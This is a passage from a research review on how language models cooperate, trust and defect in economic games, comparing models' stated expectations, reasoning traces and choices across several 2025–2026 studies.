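GPT-4o returned cooperation 98 percent of the time, even though defecting would have earned it more. Trust cannot explain this, because a player who replies already knows what the other has done. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices and found that GPT-4o behaved as if each point of lead over its partner reduced the value of its own payoff by 0.61 points, compared with 0.24 for people. In one version, exploiting a cooperator earns 90 points and leaves the cooperator with 10. Under the formula, that 80-point lead reduces the value of the 90 points to GPT-4o by about 49, to 41, which is less than the 45 it gets by returning cooperation. The researchers use the formula to describe the choices and do not claim that the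 model computes anything like it.

A player who moves first has to predict the reply. In the same version, mutual defection gives each player 15 points, and GPT-4o predicted that 63 percent of participants would return cooperation and 32 percent would cooperate even after a defection. Given those predictions, cooperating first earns about 32 points on average and defecting about 39, yet GPT-4o cooperated 94 percent of the time. Its average predictions favored defecting in three of the six versions, though only narrowly in two of those, and it cooperated at least 94 percent of the time in every version.

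The prompt may have influenced these answers. Its first sample answer was to cooperate first, return cooperation and punish defection, which is almost exactly what GPT-4o did. When Lu and colleagues used the instructions written for the human participants, GPT-4o still opened with cooperation 95 percent of the time, but it also answered defection with cooperation 95 percent of the time. Its opening move therefore seems to depend less on the prompt than its response to defection does.

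The choices of o3-mini and o4-mini fit their predictions much better. Both expected little cooperation, and defecting first was the best response to that expectation. But human partners cooperated more than the models expected. In the version that most favors cooperation, two cooperators earn 75 points each, two defectors earn 30 each, and a lone defector earns 80 while the cooperator gets 20. Half of the people returned cooperation, and 4 percent cooperated after a defection. Against them, a player would average 47.5 points by cooperating first and 32 by defecting. In the games where two cooperators earned 75 each, o3-mini expected only 6 or 7 percent of participants to return cooperation, and it almost always defected.

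This comes close to distrust as defined here, since the model underestimates how often people cooperate and would lose money as a result. But it doesn't measure a default stance, because the prompt told the models to choose what they thought would maximize their points. The prompt also didn't say who the other participants were. If they had been copies of o3-mini, its predictions would have been slightly too optimistic.

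### Does assuming that people are rational produce distrust?

A model could expect defection simply because it assumes other players are rational and selfish. o3-mini's predictions in the ultimatum game support this explanation. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejecting it leaves both with very little. A responder who cares only about money accepts even a very unequal split, but people sometimes reject one because it is unfair. With the most unequal split, 81 percent of people accepted, while o3-mini expected 94 percent to accept.

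o3-mini overestimated how often people accept unfair offers and underestimated how often they return cooperation. Both errors would make sense if o3-mini assumes that people take whatever pays them most. A general suspicion of other players would not explain both, because a suspicious player would worry about rejection. Not all models overestimate how selfishly rational people are, since GPT-4o expected 67 percent of participants to return cooperation and only 31 percent did.

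This assumption would produce distrust only in some games. It predicts betrayal in a one-shot dilemma or trust game, cooperation in a harmony game, and no particular move in a stag hunt. It also combines two separate ideas, that people calculate well and that they care only about themselves. Someone who calculates perfectly but values fairness may still return cooperation.

A model may not have a single expectation of how others will behave. When Yan and colleagues asked models what share of the money trust-game receivers would return, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B each gave answers that formed two separate clusters, so a model's average answer would describe neither cluster.

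### Training a move without the matching belief

Lu and colleagues also trained two new versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of the sequential dilemma. In one set of examples, the player maximized their own expected points. In the other, the player gave equal weight to those points and to what they would earn if everyone acted as they did. Both sets used the same beliefs about others, which were the expectations people reported (shown in the table above), but differed in what the player valued.

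After training, the self-interested version always opened with cooperation and never reciprocated it. It predicted that about half of the other participants would cooperate whether it cooperated or defected. If those predictions were right, opening with defection would have earned it more in all six versions of the game. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too many examples in which cooperation was the best opening. It seems to have learned to open with cooperation better than it learned to calculate which opening would earn more.

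The version trained on the moral rule returned cooperation 89 percent of the time and predicted that 80 percent of others would do the same, although the figure in its training examples was 28 percent. A model's stated belief may therefore partly reflect its own behavior, in which case the belief cannot fully explain that behavior.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that another kind of training reduced both the share of money that models sent in a trust game and the share they expected back. Both shares fell in all five training runs, across three families of models. The models may have sent less because they expected less back, but the training could also have changed each separately.

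### Reputation, conduct and facial expressions

If defection depends on what a model expects, evidence about the partner should change whether the model defects. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied three kinds of evidence in a 20-round dilemma. They presented the game as a choice between a green and a blue project. If both players choose green, each gets 5 points, and if both choose blue, each gets 3. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue gets 7 and the other gets 2.

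The researchers told each model that its partner was an anonymous person recruited online, although a program made the partner's moves. They described the partner as cooperative or competitive, or said nothing about the partner's reputation. The program was either generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to encourage the model to cooperate while scoring higher itself. After each round, the models saw a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative face smiled after joint cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the model. A competitive face did the reverse, and a third kind stayed neutral.

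The newer models in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Reputation mattered less. They cooperated 62 percent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42 percent with those described as competitive. When the models were told nothing about a partner's reputation, their play best matched strategies that open with cooperation. When told that a partner was competitive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to defect briefly and then switch to cooperation if the partner proved generous, as a player would if it took the warning seriously at first and then revised its view.

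Some models with freely available weights were much slower to adjust. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with a partner described as competitive, even when that partner played generously. The description seems to have influenced them more than the partner's actual play did.

Before each round, de Melo and colleagues asked the models how likely the partner was to cooperate. The older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) largely made choices that matched these expectations. The newer models' expectations also changed with the partner's face, but their choices overall did not. A competitive face could make them less confident that the partner would cooperate without making them defect.

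Expectations and choices differed most in the last round, when cooperating could no longer earn a later reward. The table shows results against generous partners, with ranges covering every combination of reputation and facial expression. An expectation of 1 means that the model rated the partner's cooperation as almost certain.

| Player | Expected cooperation, last round | Actual cooperation, last round |
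|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.91–1.00 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77–0.98 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40–0.99 | 41–100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25–1.00 | 0–100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.38–1.00 | 5–100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16–0.88 | 0% |
| People | about 0.6–0.7 | 39–68% |

GPT-5.2 always defected, whether or not it expected cooperation, so its last move did not show how far it trusted its partner. Gemini 3 Flash behaved more like people who cooperate when they expect the other person to. With a partner of unknown reputation, it cooperated in 10 of 10 final rounds when the face was neutral and in 2 of 10 when the face was competitive. A self-interested player would have defected in both conditions. Gemini's expectation of cooperation was 0.97 with the neutral face and 0.60 with the competitive one.

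Even after 19 rounds of generous play, GPT-4o put the probability that a partner described as competitive would cooperate at only 0.38 to 0.53, and it cooperated in 5 to 28 percent of final rounds. However, the generous program did not forgive every defection, so GPT-4o's own defections may have partly justified its low estimates. Asking for these estimates may also have affected its choices, since Akata and colleagues found that asking a model to predict its partner's move can improve coordination.

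### Defecting when cooperation always pays

de Melo and colleagues used the same procedure for a harmony game. In this version, choosing green earns 8 points if the partner also chooses green and 7 if not. Choosing blue earns 7 points if the partner chooses green and only 3 if the partner chooses blue.

Choosing green earns more points even for a player who is certain of betrayal, so neither distrust nor caution can explain choosing blue. Competitiveness doesn't explain it either, because both players earn 7 when their choices differ, so defecting alone doesn't put a player ahead. A player might defect to persuade an uncooperative partner to change, rather than out of caution, but that would mean giving up 4 points now for a possible gain of 1 point in each later round.

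The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time in this game. They defected more against partners with bad reputations or extortionate strategies, though neither was a reason to defect. GPT-4o explained one defection by saying it was "likely safer" to choose blue again after both players had done so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that choosing blue guaranteed at least 7 points, when blue could have earned only 3. These explanations suggest that the models misread the payoffs and tended to match their partner's behavior.

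This result makes it harder to interpret the same models' behavior in the dilemma. Defecting there against someone with a bad reputation looks like a sensible response to distrust, but a model that also defects against such partners when cooperation always yields a higher payoff may have a habit of treating partners as they seem to deserve.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round of the harmony game. With reasoning effort set to the minimum, they defected only once, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose blue in round five and explained that it hoped to make an uncooperative partner reconsider. None of the six models with freely available weights cooperated every time, although some were also trained to reason before answering.

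### Following belief through a chain of thought

A model's answer to a single question shows little about how its belief affects its choice. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tracked both as a model reasoned. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. It played 50 games against each of five programs, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

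Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave no fixed length, only a 70 percent chance of another round. It also included the results of up to ten recent rounds and an instruction to act in the model's long-run interest, so this experiment doesn't measure a default stance. The move names, Cooperate and Defect, could also trigger learned responses.

After the model finished reasoning about a round, the researchers divided its chain of thought into sentences. They cut the text off after the first sentence, asked the model which of the five programs it was facing, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They asked separately whether it would cooperate or defect. They repeated both questions after every sentence, which let them plot how the model's belief and intended action changed during its reasoning. The table compares the results before any reasoning with those at the end.

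| Partner | Best response | Partner identified: before | Partner identified: after | Probability of best response: before | Probability of best response: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Moves at random | Defect | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the first betrayal | Cooperate until then, defect afterward | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
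| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Before reasoning, the model identified constant defectors 91 percent of the time but gave its own defection a probability of only 34 percent. It predicted betrayal but still leaned toward cooperating. Its intended action shifted to defection only as it reasoned.

Changes in belief usually came before changes in the intended action. For all five partners, a shift in belief predicted a later shift in action better than a shift in action predicted a later shift in belief. The model's view of a partner that always defected typically settled 29 percent of the way through the reasoning, and its view of tit-for-tat at 88 percent. Its intended action settled at about 98 percent. This order is consistent with beliefs guiding actions but does not prove it, because something else in the reasoning could change both, one after the other. Tirapongprasert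 and colleagues describe the beliefs as guiding the decision without being its only cause.

In some games, the model came to trust that its partner would cooperate, then exploited it by defecting. In round 14 of a game against the program that always cooperates, the model reviewed the history several times and concluded that its partner cooperated regardless of what it did. About five sentences later, its intended action switched to defection. Over the last ten rounds of such games, the model was virtually certain that its partner would always cooperate, and its average probability of defecting was 98 percent.

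### When uncertainty leads to defection

When the model couldn't tell which program it faced, it usually defected. Defecting works well against a partner who moves at random, because it averages 3 points a round while cooperating averages 1.5. So the model identified a random partner only a quarter of the time but still made the best move in 87 percent of cases.

The same tendency loses points against tit-for-tat. With a 70 percent chance of another round, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat can expect 10 points in total, and one who always defects about 7.3. Even after both have started defecting, a player who returns to cooperation can expect 7 points, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect, because the player gives up 1 point in the current round but earns 3 in each later one.

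The model often failed to make that return. The average probability it assigned to its partner being tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have started every series of defections. Within a round, the model's belief tended to come before its action, but over a whole game its own defections led its partner to defect, which made the partner look untrustworthy.

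In 94.6 percent of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model finally misidentified its opponent, it had identified it correctly at some point in its reasoning. In one example, the model was nearly certain of tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 until sentence 67, when it revisited one of its own earlier defections. Within eight sentences, it had abandoned the correct answer and begun leaning toward defection.

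Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because the prompt showed only ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and a constant defector look the same. A careful player would remain unsure which it faced and could test the partner by cooperating once, defecting in the next round and watching whether the partner copies the cooperation. The test loses 1 point against a constant defector and gains about 3.6 points against tit-for-tat if the player then returns to cooperation. It is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 22 percent, so the model needed to be quite sure that its partner would always defect before giving up on cooperation.

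### Unspoken words about exploitation

A model might expect exploitation without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for signs of this with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in these estimates 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model wrote any of them.

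Across all the games, the researchers counted how often groups of related words appeared among the 20 strongest candidates. One group, including "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", tended to appear early in the reasoning and then fade. In 97 percent of the rounds where this group appeared in the estimates, the model never wrote any of its words. For the group of words built on "exploit", the figure was 74 percent.

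Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret such words as unspoken concern about being exploited, but "exploit" can also refer to what the model might do to its partner. These words appeared in 25 percent of reasoning segments about random partners and 23 percent of those about partners that always cooperate. They were least common, at 14 percent, against partners that always defect. If they mainly expressed fear, they should have been common when the partner was hostile. The pattern fits at least as well with a model considering whether to take advantage of its partner.

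The other words are ambiguous too. Game theorists call the payoff for cooperating with a defector the "sucker's payoff", so "sucker" may show only that the model recognizes the Prisoner's Dilemma. The readouts show that ideas related to exploitation are present while the model reasons, including some that it leaves out of its explanation. To test whether these ideas cause defection, researchers would have to suppress them and see whether the model's choice changes. Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose this kind of intervention but did not carry it out.

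### Information that the choice does not use

A model can also choose badly despite having good information about its partner. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, the payoffs were random and the opponent chose between two moves with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it answered. They compared the probe's estimates with the probabilities the model gave when they asked it directly.

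The probe was more accurate than the model's stated belief. In four of the study's five tasks, which also included a poker game and a word game, answers read from the model's internal activity were better than the ones it gave. Choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's play in about 95 percent of the games with random payoffs. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random choice, and using the probe's estimate would have closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

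A probe can show that information is available inside a model, but not that the model believes it. To test whether the information affects choices, Sobotka and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to represent a different opponent strategy. The model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. Part of the poor play came from a bias toward one of the two letters that labeled the moves. The models would also have earned higher payoffs by acting on their stated beliefs, so the problem was not limited to information they failed to report.

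These games did not offer a choice between cooperating and defecting, and the models had to answer with a single letter. The results still show why we can't assume that a defection comes from a pessimistic belief. A model could register that its partner usually cooperates and still defect in a stag hunt because it fails to use that information, or because it tends to pick the letter attached to the safe option.

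More capable models may instead have trouble working out what an opponent believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, in which one player wins by matching the other's move and the other wins by avoiding a match. GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 67 percent of 54 decisions when it had to work out the opponent's beliefs from past play, and in 96 percent when the researchers supplied those beliefs.

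The same comparison could test for distrust in a stag hunt, though not in hide-and-seek, which is purely competitive. If a model starts hunting stag only after researchers tell it that its partner usually does, it probably held back earlier because it thought its partner was unlikely to hunt stag.

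## Does reasoning before acting make models less cooperative?

Reasoning makes some models much less cooperative when they face a single decision. In repeated games the effect is small or inconsistent, and one model contributed more to a shared pool when it reasoned harder. The models that became less cooperative seem mostly to have been calculating their own payoffs, with little sign that they were guarding against betrayal. That calculation favors defecting in a single round but can favor cooperating in a long game.

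### One decision, with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play one round of a public goods game. Each of four players could keep 100 points or put them all into a pool that doubled. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. Five or six steps caused most of the drop, and asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

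In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to allow for uncertainty and maximize its self-interest, though nobody had told it to pursue its self-interest. Pal and colleagues found that several models defected almost every time they were told to maximize their own points, so a model that adopts this goal while reasoning could defect for the same reason.

Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. The table shows how often each model cooperated, first without and then with reasoning. The last column is for the dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who makes no decision.

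| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game | Share given to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off and on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

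The first three rows compare separately trained models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the dilemma even without reasoning. The last two rows are better evidence because each compares the same model with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating altogether, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior barely changed.

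The order of the options may have exaggerated some of these drops. In the prompts that Li and Shirado published, Option A always meant cooperating, so a model that tends to pick the first option when it answers without reasoning would look cooperative. The dictator game has no such options, yet every model still gave less with reasoning.

### Groups that mix the two kinds of model

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without telling them how long it would last. Groups of only GPT-4o gained an average of 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 gained 740. These figures appear to leave out the points that players received each round, which would make 4,000 the maximum. Each additional o1 player lowered the group's total.

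Within a mixed group, though, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept more of its points and still shared in the pool. Based on the models' single-round cooperation rates, one o1 player among three GPT-4o players would average about 234 points in the first round, and each of its partners 158. Four GPT-4o players would average 196 each, and four o1 players 120. If everyone in a group used GPT-4o, one user would gain by switching to o1 alone, but all of them would earn less if they all switched.

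The two models also adjusted to each other. GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, and o1 contributed somewhat more, so o1 was evidently not following a fixed rule of defecting. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate started at about 58 percent and ended below 50 percent.

In one game, the effect of reasoning on punishment varied by developer. The model saw one participant take points from another and could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But DeepSeek-R1 punished the taker every time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished slightly more often with reasoning on. When the model itself had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, reasoning reduced punishment in all five pairs.

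DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the public good, yet it always gave up points to punish someone who had taken from a stranger. A player who cares only about points would not do this unless it expected to benefit later, so the phrase "calculated greed", which Li and Shirado borrowed from a study of people, does not fully describe R1.

### When players can punish free riders

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with no goal set in their prompts. In each round, a player received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups and decided how much to put into that group's pool. The pool grew by 60 percent before the group's members shared it. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on rewards gave the recipient one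 token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Chose the group with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
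| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

People in the earlier experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Every reasoning model contributed less than any of the other models. However, the researchers asked every model to write down its reasoning before stating its contribution, and Llama 3.3 70B still gave nearly everything, so writing out reasons does not by itself lead to free riding. The difference must come from the length or kind of reasoning, or from something else about the models.

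By contrast, o3-mini contributed more with more reasoning effort, with its average contribution rising from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. Its earnings nevertheless fell from 43.7 tokens per round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, below the 40 tokens it would have earned if no one had contributed or punished anyone. Without punishment, the contributions at high effort would have brought average earnings to about 47.5 tokens, so punishment apparently reduced average earnings by more than 10 tokens a round. The high-effort figures come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview.

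### Calculation or fear?

The dictator game is the best evidence that fear of betrayal is not the main reason models cooperate less after reasoning. The partner in this game cannot betray the model, so a model that gives less after reasoning isn't protecting itself.

The reasons models gave in the public goods game mostly fit this explanation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons into 15 types, allowing several types for each decision. They compared the four non-reasoning models, which they classed as increasingly cooperative, with o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. The table shows how often each type appeared.

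| Type of reason | Contributing: cooperative models | Contributing: o1-mini | Choosing a group: cooperative models | Choosing a group: o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% | 83.1% | 28.7% |
| Benefiting from others without giving back | 0.1% | 28.3% | 2.9% | 20.4% |
| Equilibrium or rational self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Avoiding risk, complexity or retaliation | 25.8% | 6.3% | 12.0% | 55.5% |

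o1-mini mentioned risk and retaliation less often than the cooperative models did when deciding how much to contribute, the opposite of what we would expect if it were acting out of fear. In one example, it noted that others had been contributing around 10 tokens and concluded that contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff". It expected its partners to keep contributing and planned to take advantage of them.

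Caution played a larger part in o1-mini's choice of group, which it often justified as a way to avoid unpredictable outcomes or complexity. It mentioned fear of retaliation or punishment in 7.4 percent of these decisions, about as often as the cooperative models did (6.1 percent). So even here, it seemed to be avoiding an uncertain and complicated game more than hostile partners.

This evidence has limits. The category for equilibrium reasoning includes arguments based on what other players are likely to do, so some expectations of defection may be counted as equilibrium reasoning. The reasons a model writes may also differ from what causes its choice, and the results for o1-mini may not hold for other models.

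Self-interest doesn't neatly separate the two kinds of model either, since the cooperative models cited their own payoff in 84.5 percent of contribution decisions. Llama 3.3 70B explained one full contribution by saying that it would increase the project's earnings and therefore Llama's own. In a group of seven, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so the argument works only if contributing earns rewards or encourages others to give. Llama did mention that its contribution might influence how others used rewards and punishments, while o1-mini left out any such effect on the other players.

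### Changing the amount of reasoning in repeated games

Affonso tested two models with thinking mode off and on, in the same ten-round games against the same kinds of opponent. The first-round rates below are calculated from the other published figures, as in the earlier table of Affonso's results.

| Model | First round | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
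| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 66% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | about 71% | 67.9% | 3.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 33% | 54.0% | 11.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | about 41% | 50.1% | 6.6% | 26.5% |

Turning thinking on hardly changed either model's overall cooperation rate. If anything, the models opened with cooperation slightly more often and forgave defection slightly less. If reasoning made them more suspicious of strangers, we would expect them to open with cooperation less often. With thinking off, the models could still explain themselves in their visible answers, so this compares more reasoning with less, rather than with none.

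*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in these on-and-off comparisons, with a medium amount of reasoning and with instructions to answer without any. In single-round dilemmas, it nearly always defected in both conditions. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 1.77 points per round in both, where constant mutual defection earns 1 and constant mutual cooperation earns 2. Payoffs also depend on what partners do, so equal payoffs do not prove equal cooperation rates, but they give no sign that reasoning made the model less cooperative.

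Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, so these results don't show the models' default stance. That instruction may also have left little for reasoning to change in the single-round games. The researchers conclude that modern models defect in such games whether or not they reason. Gemini 3 Flash's results support this, but their other example of a non-reasoning model, a version of Qwen3-30B, wrote out its reasoning before choosing, as instructed.

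Switching off reasoning might not remove its influence either. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by earlier reasoning. A model could then have learned that defecting is advantageous and give that answer without working it out. Models can also turn uncooperative in long games even when they don't reason first. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B cooperated 87 percent of the time in one dilemma when it had no record of past rounds, but only 25 percent when it had a record of 80.

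### Why the same calculation can favor cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues base a proof on the threat of permanent defection, which can sustain cooperation in long games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator earns nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator therefore gains 1 point in that round but, if the partner never cooperates again, loses 1 point in every later round.

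If there are no later rounds, the player keeps the gain and loses nothing. With an 80 percent chance of another round each time, as in the experiment, a player can expect four more rounds and would lose 4 points to gain 1. In general, if the chance of another round is d, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d). Against a partner who responds this way, cooperation is worthwhile when

gain from defecting now ≤ d/(1 − d) × loss in each later round.

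The calculation is selfish throughout, and only the value of d changes the answer.

Li and Shirado told their models only that "future interaction" was uncertain, without specifying d. By the same formula, players could sustain cooperation in their dilemma if the chance of another round was at least one half, and in their public goods game if it was at least one third. Defecting was therefore not the only rational choice under these instructions. The reasoning models that defected may have assumed that the game would end after one round, ignored the future, or doubted that their partners would reciprocate.

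Repetition raised average payoffs across the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested. In the dilemma, the models earned about 77 percent of the possible gain from mutual cooperation. Their most common written reasons for cooperating were their own payoff and strategic equilibrium. The newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues studied cooperated about five times as often with generous partners as with extortionate ones. Both studies' results are evidence against the idea that reasoning models are uncooperative by nature.

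The models did much worse in a three-player public goods game, where they earned only about a third of the possible gain. The ratio of the immediate gain from defecting to the later loss is the same as in the dilemma, so the formula gives the same threshold for d. But a player must count on two partners instead of one. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. Low confidence in two strangers or difficulty working out a more complicated game could explain this.

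Self-interested reasoning can even support cooperation in a single round, if a player thinks its partner is likely to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine always defected when told the similarity was 0 percent and always cooperated when told it was 100 percent. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

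Some models treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a score of s, cooperating then earns 3s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one third. Models that reasoned harder followed this kind of formula more closely, and their written reasoning focused on their own payoffs even when they cooperated. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level of similarity, often arguing that its choice could not affect its partner's.

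## Why does a longer record of past play reduce cooperation?

A longer record reduces cooperation mainly because it still includes old defections. When experimenters filled an equally long record with cooperation, models cooperated more than they did with a short record. It is less clear whether a record of defections makes models expect betrayal or whether they just continue the pattern.

The main evidence comes from *The Memory Curse*, an experiment with seven open-weight models. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt stated a 99 percent chance of another round after each one. These conditions should favor cooperation even among selfish players. The researchers varied how many past rounds the prompt displayed, from none to 80, and ran each combination three times. They told the models to maximize their long-run total payoff, so the results don't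 measure the models' default stance.

The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, and the public goods game had three players and a pool that grew by half. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differed, the lower claimant received the lower claim plus 2 points, and the higher claimant received the lower claim minus 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. In the trust game, both players chose at the same time. In a single round, one player always earned more by defecting, while the other earned more by defecting only if its partner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

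The table shows cooperation rates with 2 visible rounds and then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
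| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by 3 to 85 percentage points. The researchers classed the other ten as immune because cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more, although Qwen's cooperation rate in the trust game fell to 90 percent with ten visible rounds.

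Qwen's drop in the traveler's dilemma is smaller than it looks. Its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points, which means its copies mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4. gpt-oss 20B did collapse in the same game, with its payoff falling from 3.53 to 2.17, close to the minimum.

In all 28 combinations, models cooperated less when they could see no past rounds than when they could see two. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma cooperated in 3 percent of rounds without a record and in almost every round with a record of one round. This makes sense because players who can't see past moves can't reward or punish each other for them.

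### How one defection can end cooperation

The models' answers varied randomly, so a usually cooperative model could occasionally defect. The researchers suggest that its partner then retaliates, and that a longer record keeps both defections in the prompt for more rounds.

A longer record is more likely to contain an accidental defection. If each of two players defects by accident once in every hundred moves, a two-round record will contain no defections 96 percent of the time, but an 80-round record will contain none only 20 percent of the time. A player who retaliates whenever it sees a defection can return to cooperation quickly with the short record, because the defection soon drops out of the record. With the long record, it will usually find a defection to retaliate against, and each retaliation adds another.

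This also suggests that the models in the immune combinations may not be especially forgiving. Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever they had a record, so they had almost no defections to forgive, and their cooperation doesn't show how they would respond to one.

The researchers tested whether the length of the record or its content reduced cooperation in the trust game, using five models. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated.

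| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds and 78 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

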